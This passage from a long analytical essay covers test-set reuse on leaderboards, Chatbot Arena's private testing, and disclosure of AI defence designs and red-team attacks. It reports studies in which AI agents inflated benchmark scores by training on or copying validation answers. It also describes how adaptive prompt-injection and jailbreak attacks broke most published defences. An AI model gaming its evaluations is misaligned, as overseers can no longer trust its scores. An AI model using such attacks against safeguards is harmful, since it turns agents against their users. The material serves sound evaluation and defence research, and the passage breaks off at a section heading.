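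This bound covers the 400 random sets in the voting attack, since the team could have written them all down in advance, but not the final vote, whose score is 19 points too high. The team built the final vote from the earlier scores, so it depends on the test set. Researchers call such submissions adaptive.

For *k* adaptive submissions to a yes/no test of *n* items with ordinary scores, the worst-case gap grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019). The voting attack produces a gap of roughly √(*k*/*n*) ÷ π until the gap gets large. Organisers who expect 4,000 submissions instead of 400 need about a quarter more items to keep the same guarantee for submissions fixed in advance, but ten times as many to hold the voting attack to the same gap.

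### The Ladder

Organisers can also give contestants less to learn from. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a team clearly improves. The organisers choose a step size η, and for each submission the algorithm does the following:

1. Calculate the submission's error rate on the hidden test set.
2. If this is lower than the last reported error rate by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it.
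3. Otherwise, report the old error rate again.

Suppose η is 1 point and a team's reported error rate is 20%. If the team submits a model with a 19.4% error rate, it sees 20% again. A model with an 18.7% error rate is reported as 19%. After that, the reported rate will change only if the team submits a model with an error rate below 18%.

With a step of 5 points, the voting attack gets almost no information. The first random set will usually get a reported error rate of 50%. A later set changes that figure only if its error rate is below 45%, which is more than three standard deviations better than average and has a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The attacker keeps seeing "50%" and can't tell which sets to flip.

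The reported rate can fall only about 1/η times, so the Ladder's output is short. Blum and Hardt use this to prove that its error grows at most in proportion to (log(*kn*) ÷ *n*)^(1/3), which increases far more slowly with *k* than √(*k*/*n*). They also prove that no method can beat √(log *k* ÷ *n*) in the worst case. But the Ladder's guarantee is weak for small tests. With 1,000 items and 400 submissions, it allows a gap of more than 30 points, which is worse than the attack achieves against an ordinary leaderboard. At this size, the better evidence for the Ladder is a simulation with 4,000 scored labels, where the reported error stayed within the range that luck alone would produce for the best of *k* random submissions, even though Blum and Hardt had adapted the attack to the Ladder.

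The simulation used a version that doesn't need a fixed step. It reports an improvement only if the new submission beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. For example, if the two give different answers to 100 of 1,000 yes/no questions, the new one has to get more than about 10 additional answers right. This is a fairly lenient test, and Blum and Hardt describe its use as heuristic, since adaptive submissions violate its assumptions.

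The Ladder seems to do honest contestants little harm. When Blum and Hardt used it to recalculate the leaderboards of a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams, only a few places in the top ten changed. The changes weren't statistically significant, but after a correction for multiple comparisons, neither were the gaps between first place and seven of the other nine submissions in the top ten.

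A more serious weakness is that one person can open several accounts and collect separate feedback on each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the Ladder then needs a test set that grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank instead of one for each team. This makes extra accounts useless, but a team then gets no feedback until it beats another team's score.

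### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, start from a different observation. A team already knows how well its model does on the training data. If the model does about equally well on the hidden data, the organisers can simply confirm this and give away very little. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, has a threshold *T*, a noise level and a budget *B*. For each model it does the following:

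1. Compare the average score on the training data with the average on the hidden data.
2. If the two differ by less than *T* plus some random noise, report the training score.
3. Otherwise, report the hidden score plus random noise, and reduce *B* by one.
4. When *B* reaches zero, stop answering.

Without the noise, a team could make tiny changes to a model and see when the answer switches. Dwork and colleagues prove that the algorithm can answer a number of questions exponential in *n*, as long as the number of times it detects overfitting grows more slowly than *n*².

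Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data. Each of 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden examples had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no model could truly beat 50% accuracy. The simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined the 500 that looked best on the training data. With an ordinary hidden set, this model scored over 63%. An honest analyst could easily make this mistake, since checking attributes against a second dataset sounds careful. With Thresholdout, the analyst got a roughly correct estimate of the model's accuracy. In another run, 20 attributes carried real information, and the analyst still found a good model with Thresholdout. These experiments added less noise than the proof requires, so they show that the method can work in practice but don't test the guarantee.

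Thresholdout suits a contest less well than the Ladder because it needs a training score to compare with the test score, and many contestants submit only a list of answers. Its budget is also hard to allocate. If all teams share it, one careless or hostile team can use it up for everybody. If each team has its own, people again have a reason to open more accounts.

### What a ruling reveals about the test

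The same mathematics can measure how much a debate about the rules reveals about the test items. Most rulings reveal nothing, because the organisers would rule the same way whatever the items were. The SaTML ruling on capitals, for example, would have been the same if every secret had been different.

Some rulings do depend on the test data. For example, organisers may check a contestant's claim that an answer in the hidden key is wrong, and agree. If AIcrowd had publicly rejected a White-Box entry for doing much worse on the unscored networks than on the public ones, contestants would have learned something about the unscored networks. A yes/no ruling of this kind reveals at most one bit, which is the amount of information in an answer when "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

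Suppose the organisers make 50 such rulings. There are 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of answers, and each leads a team to one particular final entry. So somebody who knew exactly how the team would react could list all its possible final entries before the organisers had even chosen the test items. The bound for submissions fixed in advance therefore applies, with *k* = 2⁵⁰:

ε = √(ln(2 × 2⁵⁰ ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2*n*)

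For 1,000 items this is 13.8 points at 95% confidence, and for 10,000 items it is 4.4. Without any rulings the figures would be 4.3 and 1.4, so some of the gap is ordinary sampling error. Dwork and colleagues call this reasoning a description-length argument. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) states it in the form used here.

The 13.8-point bound is only about twice the gap a team could produce with the voting attack. That attack uses just one bit of each score, whether it is above or below half. If organisers answered 50 questions of the form "does this entry get more than half right?", a team could reach about 57% by guessing, a gap of 7 points. But the team would have to design its questions to extract information about the hidden answers, and organisers would be unlikely to answer them as rule questions.

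Making the rulings public raises the bound only slightly, from 13.8 to 14.7 points for 100 teams and 1,000 items. All teams see the same 50 answers, so covering all 100 final entries at once only multiplies the number of possible entries by 100.

Organisers can also limit how often they say yes. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate algorithm answers yes/no questions about hidden data until it has given a fixed number of positive answers, then stops. If at most 5 of the 50 rulings can be "yes", there are about 2.4 million possible sequences instead of 10¹⁵, and the bound falls to 9.6 points. The limit works because contestants learn little from a long run of "no" answers.

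Scores are usually a much greater risk to the test items than discussion of the rules, because they leak far more information. A score on 1,000 yes/no questions can take 1,001 values, which is almost 10 bits. A team that receives 400 exact scores could get nearly 4,000 bits, and the bound then exceeds 100 points and gives no guarantee. Real submissions rarely extract nearly that much, but organisers who worry about overfitting should restrict score feedback first.

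This calculation leaves out the reasons that often come with a ruling. "No, because a third of the hidden questions are in Hausa" gives contestants much more than one bit of information. The calculation also leaves out loopholes in the scorer, which contestants can share on a forum without revealing any test data.

### ImageNet and Kaggle

In practice, researchers have reused test sets for years with less damage than the worst-case theory allows. The best-known evidence comes from Recht and colleagues, who in 2018 and 2019 built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), following the original procedures as closely as they could. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports accuracy drops on the new test sets of 3 to 15% for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% for ImageNet.

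Recht and colleagues attribute these drops mostly to differences between the old and new pictures rather than to overfitting. If researchers had merely learned the quirks of the old test set, newer models should have lost their lead on the new one, but Bertran and colleagues summarise the result as showing that improvements on the old test largely carried over. This supports the ranking of the models more than their accuracy figures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* points out that no study had isolated what happens to a ranking when people tune every model in it on the test set.

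Contests provide a more direct check, since many already have a second test set. In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined over a hundred Kaggle contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. During each contest, teams repeatedly saw their scores on one part of the hidden data, and Kaggle used another part for the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the two parts and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

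Several factors plausibly limit overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who react only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Feldman and colleagues show that a test with many classes is harder to exploit than a yes/no test, because a random guess is rarely right. The main term in their worst-case bound shrinks by a factor of roughly √*m* for *m* classes. Contestants also tend to submit similar models that make similar mistakes, so the number of truly different entries is smaller than the number of submissions.

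Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that good methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. They gave AI agents based on Claude Opus eight machine-learning tasks and let them try up to several hundred models on each, scoring the models on a validation set. A separate hidden set showed no overfitting. An AI model then summarised each successful method in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the method from the summary and the training data alone. In 38 of 41 cases, the reproduction came within 5% of the original's performance or beat it. A summary that short can hold little information about individual test items.

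They also replaced the scores with a single bit indicating whether a model had beaten the previous best. The agents did as well on all eight tasks as they had with full scores, or slightly better. Organisers may therefore be able to withhold most of the feedback without much harm to honest teams. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 test items, only about 14 million sequences of answers are possible for the seventh improvement, and the bound on overfitting at that point is 4.7 points.

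### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Contestants can also inflate their scores by choosing which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) mainly criticizes Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, for allowing this. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, allowing for the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time when the two are compared.

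Singh and colleagues analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and then published only one score. Meta tested 27 versions before its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

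The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if all the versions of a model are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error on the identical copies overlap, so the difference is noise. That is true, but a company exploits that noise when it picks its highest score. The margins were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

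Arena's own estimate is smaller, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The two figures are compatible because scores vary less by chance when there are more votes, so picking the best score inflates the result less. A lead of 11 points means winning about 51.6% of comparisons, a small advantage that can still move a model up a few places in a close ranking.

Arena had a stronger criticism of the simulation behind the paper's largest numbers, which was that the result depends almost entirely on how much the researchers assume scores vary between versions. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. These figures can't both describe the same simulation. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so the first figure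 implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions, while the second implies about 27.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues call private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena says it published its testing policy in March 2024, lets any provider submit as many versions as the site has room for, and publishes results only for models the public can use. The developer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response avoided the main issue, which is that companies can pick a winner from dozens of versions while the other scores stay secret.

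Arena's best defence is that it keeps collecting votes on new questions. Once a model is public, fresh votes gradually remove the bias, which can't happen with a fixed test set. But Arena had been announcing scores after 2,000 votes counted from the start of testing, so the votes that helped a company choose its model also contributed to the score at launch, when it got the most attention. In its reply, Arena said that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it planned to label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. The fix is sensible, but the threshold is odd, because a company that tests exactly 10 versions avoids the label and still gets about three-quarters of the benefit it would get from testing 27.

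Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and limit companies to perhaps three private versions at a time. Publishing every score makes selective reporting easy to see. In a contest with a fixed hidden test set, it would also give rivals more feedback, especially if they can see the entries as well as the scores. Organisers of such contests would do better to wait until submissions close before publishing the full record.

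The paper also argues that companies can use the questions they collect to train models for the site. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. The experiment does show that training on one test's style of question can greatly improve results on a similar test with little improvement on other tasks.

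### Why safety contests may do worse than Kaggle

The Kaggle results come from contests in which overfitting the public leaderboard usually didn't help contestants win, since the prizes depended on other data. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* recommends this arrangement, with final scores based only on items that have never contributed to a reported score. Contestants have much more reason to exploit the visible score when it brings money or publicity, as in Chatbot Arena.

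Safety contests also often have features that make an attack easier. Many ask for a yes/no judgement, such as whether a request is dangerous, so they lack the protection that comes from having many classes. Their test sets can be small, because people have to write and check the items. With 400 submissions, the voting attack scores 69% on a test of 1,000 questions, but it would score about 87% on a test of 200.

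Automation removes another protection, human boredom. A person is unlikely to prepare 2,600 random submissions, but a short program can do it in seconds, and AI agents can try thousands of less obvious ideas. The honest agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiment are reassuring up to a point. The researchers then told the agents to maximise their validation score at all costs and gave them the validation examples. In some tasks they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was now more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. Many of these agents had trained on the validation examples, which would be impossible in a contest that hides its answers properly. In Parameter Golf, however, every contestant had the test documents.

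*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes similar behaviour in another group's study of 13 agents on 34 tasks. In 403 runs, an agent raised its public score without improving on a private test, mostly by copying the public answers or training on them. Stronger models did this more often, and pressure made them start sooner. An explicit instruction not to use the public answers mostly stopped it, which suggests that a clearly written rule can prevent much of this behaviour even when the contestant is a program.

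Safety contests often report more than one score, for example one for blocking attacks and one for remaining useful. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this weakens the Ladder's protection. A single score allows only a limited number of clear records, but with several scores an entry can set a record for one combination of them, such as 70% safety and 30% usefulness, without being the best at anything else. This makes many more records possible, and each one gives the team new information. The test set only has to grow with log *k* when the number of scores is fixed, but it has to grow with √*k* when the number of scores grows in proportion to log *k*.

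One experiment tested this kind of attack on saved results from four well-known language-model benchmarks. The attacker took two real models and made thousands of random rules for deciding which of them should answer each question. It then combined the rules that the feedback favoured by majority vote, much as in the attack with random answers. When the leaderboard reported only new records in the overall score, the combination was a false winner in 48.5% of trials, meaning it came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the leaderboard reported task-by-task scores for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, the combination was a false winner in 95.2% of trials. The attack never produced a true winner.

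Three of the four attacks used 32,768 submissions, which would take one team almost two years at 50 a day. The fourth used 2,048, which would take 41 days. Allouah and Duchi don't claim that ordinary developers do anything like this, and nobody yet knows how often the problem arises in normal work. They also found that requiring a minimum improvement helps. On one of the four sets, a margin of half a percentage point cut false winners to 8.4% with a single score and 66.8% with separate ones. Larger margins cut them further but also hid some real improvements.

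## Whether attackers should know how a defence works

A hidden test set loses value once contestants learn what is in it. A defence may also score worse once attackers learn how it works, but in that case the lower score may simply be the more accurate one. The case for telling attackers runs as follows:

1. People who attack a real system eventually learn how its defence works.
2. A defence that fails once attackers know its design is weak.
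3. A test that hides the design can give such a defence a good score.
4. Such a test therefore overstates how safe the system is.

People who disagree mostly doubt that attackers always learn the design, or that it is fair to call a defence "weak" if it works until they do.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The argument is much older than AI. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy, and that an enemy should be able to steal it "without causing trouble". In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) trace the idea from Kerckhoffs to Claude Shannon's shorter version, "The enemy knows the system being used". Security researchers now usually say that a system should stay secure when attackers know everything about it except the key.

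A key is a short random string that selects one of a huge number of possible encryptions. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the defender can calculate how long guessing would take. The defender can also replace a key in seconds. An army that loses a cipher machine changes its keys and keeps using its other machines.

It is hard to say what the key of an AI safeguard would be. The obvious candidate is a filter's weights, the numbers inside it, which a company can keep secret, but attackers can succeed without them. They need only one harmful prompt that the filter wrongly accepts, and there may be a great many. Replacing the weights means training a new filter, which takes far longer than changing a key and may leave many of the same mistakes in place.

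A defence called Data Sentinel has something closer to a key, a secret string that the defender can change every time. It prompts a second model to repeat the string while ignoring the text under inspection, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, still got past it in every case. The example attack they print doesn't contain the string, so changing the string would probably not have helped.

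Kerckhoffs's principle is more useful for testing AI defences than for designing them. Testers can assume that attackers know the design, but designers of a filter that relies on a language model's judgement can't yet identify a small part to keep secret and promise that the rest is safe to publish.

### What contests tell attackers

MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, applies the principle in its embedded-security contest, the eCTF. Student teams design secure software for a small electronic device and then attack one another's designs. Each team must hand over all its source code and documents, which go to the attackers. MITRE's *Rules* say this is "to discourage security-by-obscurity", meaning reliance on attackers' ignorance, and to encourage more sophisticated techniques on both sides.

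Teams can't escape the rule by writing code that nobody can follow. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires clear, well-documented source code, although teams may scramble the finished program that runs on the device. One past contest also gave points for good documentation, according to MITRE's *Documentation Points*.

Other contests, such as the SaTML secret-keeping contest, only let attackers send messages and read the replies. This is closer to the position of a stranger attacking a commercial chatbot. However, the resulting score reflects both how well a defence holds and how hard it is to work out, so a team can climb the ranking by building an unusual defence instead of a strong one.

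### Twelve published defences

Researchers who work on image classifiers learned years ago to distrust tests in which attackers do not know how a defence works. Many of them had proposed defences against small alterations to pictures that make a classifier give the wrong label. Nasr and colleagues recount that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. The field came to expect adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs against a particular defence using what is known about how it works.

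Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot this lesson when they turned to language models, and went back to testing defences on fixed lists of old attacks. Their team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email, to turn the agent against its user. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks got through. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

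The table gives their results for prompt injection against agents that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template that is not adapted to the defence.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
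| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Tested only against the fixed attack, MELON and PIGuard look perfect. PIGuard did hold up best of the seven defences, but the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

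These figures don't show how much damage disclosure does by itself, because the adaptive attackers had feedback from the system and up to 800 tries as well as knowledge of the design. Nasr and colleagues separated these advantages for MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a hidden substitute task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. Against an agent that used the model Llama 3.3 70B, an automated attacker with no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one given the paper and the code succeeded 95% of the time. MELON stopped 24% of attacks when its design was hidden and 5% when it wasn't, so hiding the design made it look nearly five times as effective, though it was not very effective either way.

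Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people took on 40 challenges. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but the organisers disguised the models' names and didn't tell anyone that defences might be in place. Contestants still beat every challenge. Both the contestants and the automated attacker tried 29 of the scenarios. The automated attacker succeeded in 69% of these, and at least one contestant succeeded in each. This comparison favours the people, because it counts a success by any of them. The best individual to try all 29 succeeded in 75%.

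The contest is awkward evidence for both sides. Every defence failed, even though contestants didn't know what defences they were facing. So a contest can expose weak defences without revealing their designs, if enough people take part and the prizes are good. Secrecy might have changed how many attempts contestants needed, but the results vary. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the MELON defence cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. With one version of GPT-5, the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%.

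### Defences tested in 2026

More researchers now test defences against attackers who know how the defence works, and the results seem to depend on the kind of defence. Those that rely on a model to recognise an attack have mostly done badly, while those that use ordinary code to restrict what an agent can do or say have done better, though often in small tests.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defences for AI agents that use websites. An attacker who knew each defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its weights, and had ten tries at each page succeeded about 92% of the time on average. Disclosure can't do much harm to most of these defences, because they hardly worked even against an attacker who knew nothing about them. When agents could read a page's code as well as look at it, this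 uninformed attacker succeeded 89% of the time with no defence and at least 87% of the time against nine of the eleven defences.

The exception was the detector SnapGuard, where the attackers' success rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6%. Nearly all of its alarms had come from a check on how complex the screen looked, and plain borders in the test's own screenshots were setting off that check. Its good score was partly an accident of the test, much like that of the filter that counts spaces. As in the table above, the informed attacker also had more tries and more feedback, so knowledge may not explain the whole rise.

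*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for Progent, which checks each action an agent proposes against rules that the agent can't override. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adapted attack may have done no better than the ordinary one because it was a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten template and a small model, and they say that a stronger attack remains to be tried.

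*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tells attackers the most about its defence, and one attacker had full inside knowledge. None of 12 attempts got the system to authorise an action. Twelve attempts prove little, since a defence that fails one time in five would still stop all 12 about 7% of the time. However, the paper also reports an exhaustive check of the guarantee those attempts tested, which covers only actions. Planted instructions could still change what the model wrote, and 6% of a fixed set did.

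In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker learned from the system's replies over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A defence that used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Ordinary code isn't enough by itself, since attackers broke Hestia's winning SaTML defence, which also used a program to alter replies.

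*AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence that rewrites users' prompts, is unusually clear about what its tests cover. It distinguishes attackers who don't know that a defence exists, attackers who know there is one but not which rule it uses, and attackers who know the rule. Its experiments cover only the first kind, and it claims no robustness against attackers who know the rule. A contest that hides designs could likewise state which kind of attacker its scores cover.

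### Time, repairs and unskilled attackers

A defence can be useful even if somebody can break it. Nasr and colleagues say they weren't studying how hard each defence was to break, but that matters a great deal to a company with millions of users. If an attack takes 100 hours of expert work, most people who want to misuse the system will give up.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of Anthropic's jailbreak filters by having testers attack them. Testers found 13 serious flaws in an older system in 695,000 queries, and two in a newer one in 226,000. Attacks that got answers to all eight dangerous test questions took an average of 27 hours to find on the older system, and the only one found on the newer system took 100 hours. The flaw counts are weaker evidence of improvement than they look, because at the old rate testers would have expected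 about four flaws in 226,000 queries, and would have found two or fewer about a fifth of the time by luck.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on a still later version, the one meant for general use, without finding an attack that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. Such results depend on who does the testing. Experts outside the paid testing programme found general jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with a lot of effort and automated tools, after the programme's own testers had found none.

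Defences that slow attackers down don't have to be secret. The eCTF rules let a device pause for five seconds when it detects an attack. If a device asks for a six-digit PIN and pauses after every wrong guess, trying all one million PINs takes 58 days. Attackers can read about the pause in the source code, but it still slows them just as much. Limits on queries work the same way. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A provider that can stop an attacker after ten attempts reduces the risk even if it announces the limit.

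Keeping a defence's design secret slows attackers down, because they need extra time to work it out. But the first attacker to do so can tell everyone else.

Companies can also repair a filter after a breach. A contest usually freezes each defence while people attack it, so it may understate how well a maintained filter would do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes fixing several weaknesses that government testers had found. After one general jailbreak, the company redesigned the safeguard instead of blocking that single attack.

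But a company can only repair breaches it knows about, and repairs can create new problems. Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector on their attack pages, and the success rate of those attacks fell from around 90% to zero. False alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one type of agent and to 76.7% for the other. The attackers didn't get another chance to attack the retrained detector, so their success rate may not stay at zero.

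The hardest objection to answer is that publishing a design helps people who would never have worked it out themselves. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make a system harder to attack, and object mainly to relying on secrecy. The MELON result gives some idea of how much knowing the design helps a capable automated attacker. It could help a beginner more, but none of these experiments measured that.

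Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, reply with a game-theoretic model in which some people look for flaws to report them and others to exploit them. Exploiting a flaw usually pays more, and a closed system costs more to examine than an open one. As a simplified example, suppose eight reporters and two exploiters are equally skilled, and a flaw is worth $1,000 to a reporter and $100,000 to an exploiter. If the system is open and free to examine, all ten look, and there is an 80% chance that a reporter finds the flaw first. If examining it costs $5,000, the reporters stay away, but both exploiters still look because each has a 50% chance of $100,000. An exploiter is then certain to find the flaw first.

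Park and Park prove a general version of this, in which exploiters are more likely to be the first to find flaws in a closed system than in an open one once enough people are looking. The result is useful but doesn't settle the question for AI safeguards. The model doesn't count delaying an attack as a benefit of a closed system. It also assumes that reported flaws get repaired, though Park and Park note that AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can fix them. Contest prizes also change the payoffs, because they can give reporters a reason to examine a closed system.

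### What a test assumes and what the public learns

Most of these objections are to publishing the design. They give organisers much less reason to withhold it from testers, who can agree to keep it private.

Anthropic gave government testers in the US and Britain details of how its safeguards were built, a record of known weaknesses and live scores from its filters. Anthropic says this helped them concentrate on promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". OpenAI gave the British testers unreleased versions of its safeguards and let them read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. The AI Security Institute, which did the British testing, also says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. None of the three describes a comparison with testers who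 lacked this access, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Conversely, a published defence can be tested on the assumption that attackers don't know its design. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, anyone could read about defences such as MELON in published papers, but the contestants didn't know they were facing them.

Testing against informed attackers seems right by default, because a company can't control what attackers will learn over the years a product is in use. Whether to publish how the defence works is a separate decision. The case for publishing is strong if the defence is a research proposal that nobody depends on yet, and weaker if millions of people already depend on it and a repair would take months. Disclosing the details privately to testers also has a drawback, since outsiders can't check the result.

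### When a rules dispute reveals a defence

Suppose a filter stops 90 of 100 attacks in a contest that hides its design. A public argument about the rules then reveals how the filter works, and it stops only 60 of the next 100. If the contest is meant to predict performance against informed attackers, 60 is the better estimate, so the argument corrected an overestimate of the filter's strength, although the filter's owners will say it ruined their result.

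But the ranking is now worse than before. The other filter leads by 30 points, but attackers haven't seen its design, and its score might have dropped to 40 if they had. The organisers can restore a fair comparison by giving attackers both designs and scoring again, or by ranking the filters only on attacks from before the disclosure. They shouldn't combine the two sets of scores.

Disclosure also damages a result if it reveals something that works like a key, such as a password or the secret string in a check like Data Sentinel's. Organisers can check for this by replacing the secret and repeating the attacks. If the defence recovers, they should discard the lower score because it reflected only the leak, but if the attacks still succeed, the design was at fault.

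Some contests set out to measure how long a defence lasts against attackers who don't know its design and have a limited number of queries. This is a reasonable goal, but revealing the design halfway through spoils the measurement, so the organisers have good reason to handle questions about defences privately and publish only general rulings.

In other contests, organisers can avoid most of the problem by announcing at the start that attackers will receive every design before the final scoring. A team that publicly asks whether its filter is allowed would then tell attackers only what they were going to read anyway, though rival defenders might still copy the idea.

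## When to publish attacks that succeeded

A reader can often just copy a successful attack, but still has to find a way past a defence after reading how it works. People who run public red-teaming events therefore have to decide whether to publish the attacks they collect immediately, wait until the developer has fixed the flaw, publish only a summary, or keep them secret for good.

Software security has a standard answer, called coordinated disclosure. It usually works like this:

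1. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker.
2. The finder sets a deadline, often 90 days.
3. The maker repairs the flaw and sends users an update.
4. The finder publishes the details once the update is out, or at the deadline if there is no update.

The deadline gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly. Publication lets others check the fix and look for the same flaw in other products.

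### Where the software practice fits AI models

Coordinated disclosure suits a filter that runs on a company's own servers. The company can change the filter for all its users at once, while a software maker has to wait for people to install an update.

The first problem is that the flaws these attacks exploit are hard to fix. A software maker can often fix a flaw by replacing a few faulty lines of code, but nobody can identify the lines that make a language model follow instructions in a malicious email. The model's developer can block the reported prompt, but a reworded version may still work.

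It is also hard to tell whether a repair has succeeded, because the same attack can work once and fail the next time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan in late 2025, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Afterwards the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, and many failed even against the model they had originally worked on. If an attack works half the time, a single failure after the developer retrains the model is weak evidence that the repair succeeded. Five failures in a row would be better evidence, since they would happen only about 3% of the time without any improvement.

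Attacks also transfer from one model to another. Of the 44 rerun attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. If a finder told only Anthropic and published after Anthropic's repair, the attack might still work on every rival product. Software has a similar problem when many products share a component, and the usual solution is to warn all the makers before publishing. With AI models, nobody knows which makers to warn until someone has tried the attack on each model.

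Some AI companies may not want reports of successful attacks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (July 2025) compared companies' bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay for reported flaws. It listed none for DeepSeek. Google's programme excluded jailbreaks, and Meta's covered only privacy and security problems.

Some attacks are unsafe to publish even after the company fixes the flaw they exploited. If a chatbot has explained how to make a nerve agent, the explanation is just as dangerous after the company blocks the prompt that produced it.

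Organisers have responded to these difficulties in very different ways:

| Event | What participants may publish | What the organisers published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's jailbreak demo, February 2025 | Whatever Anthropic's disclosure policy allows | Totals, grading errors and a brief list of methods |
| Gray Swan's agent contest, March–April 2025 | Their attacks, from 30 days after the end | Totals and a few shortened examples |
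| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b challenge, August 2025 | Their attacks, in public write-ups | The rules, and a closing workshop |
| Gray Swan's contest of late 2025 | Nothing until Gray Swan awards the prizes, under its general rules | Totals, test software and 95 attacks |
| OpenAI's biology bounties, 2025–2026 | Nothing | The rules and rewards |

### Anthropic's eight questions

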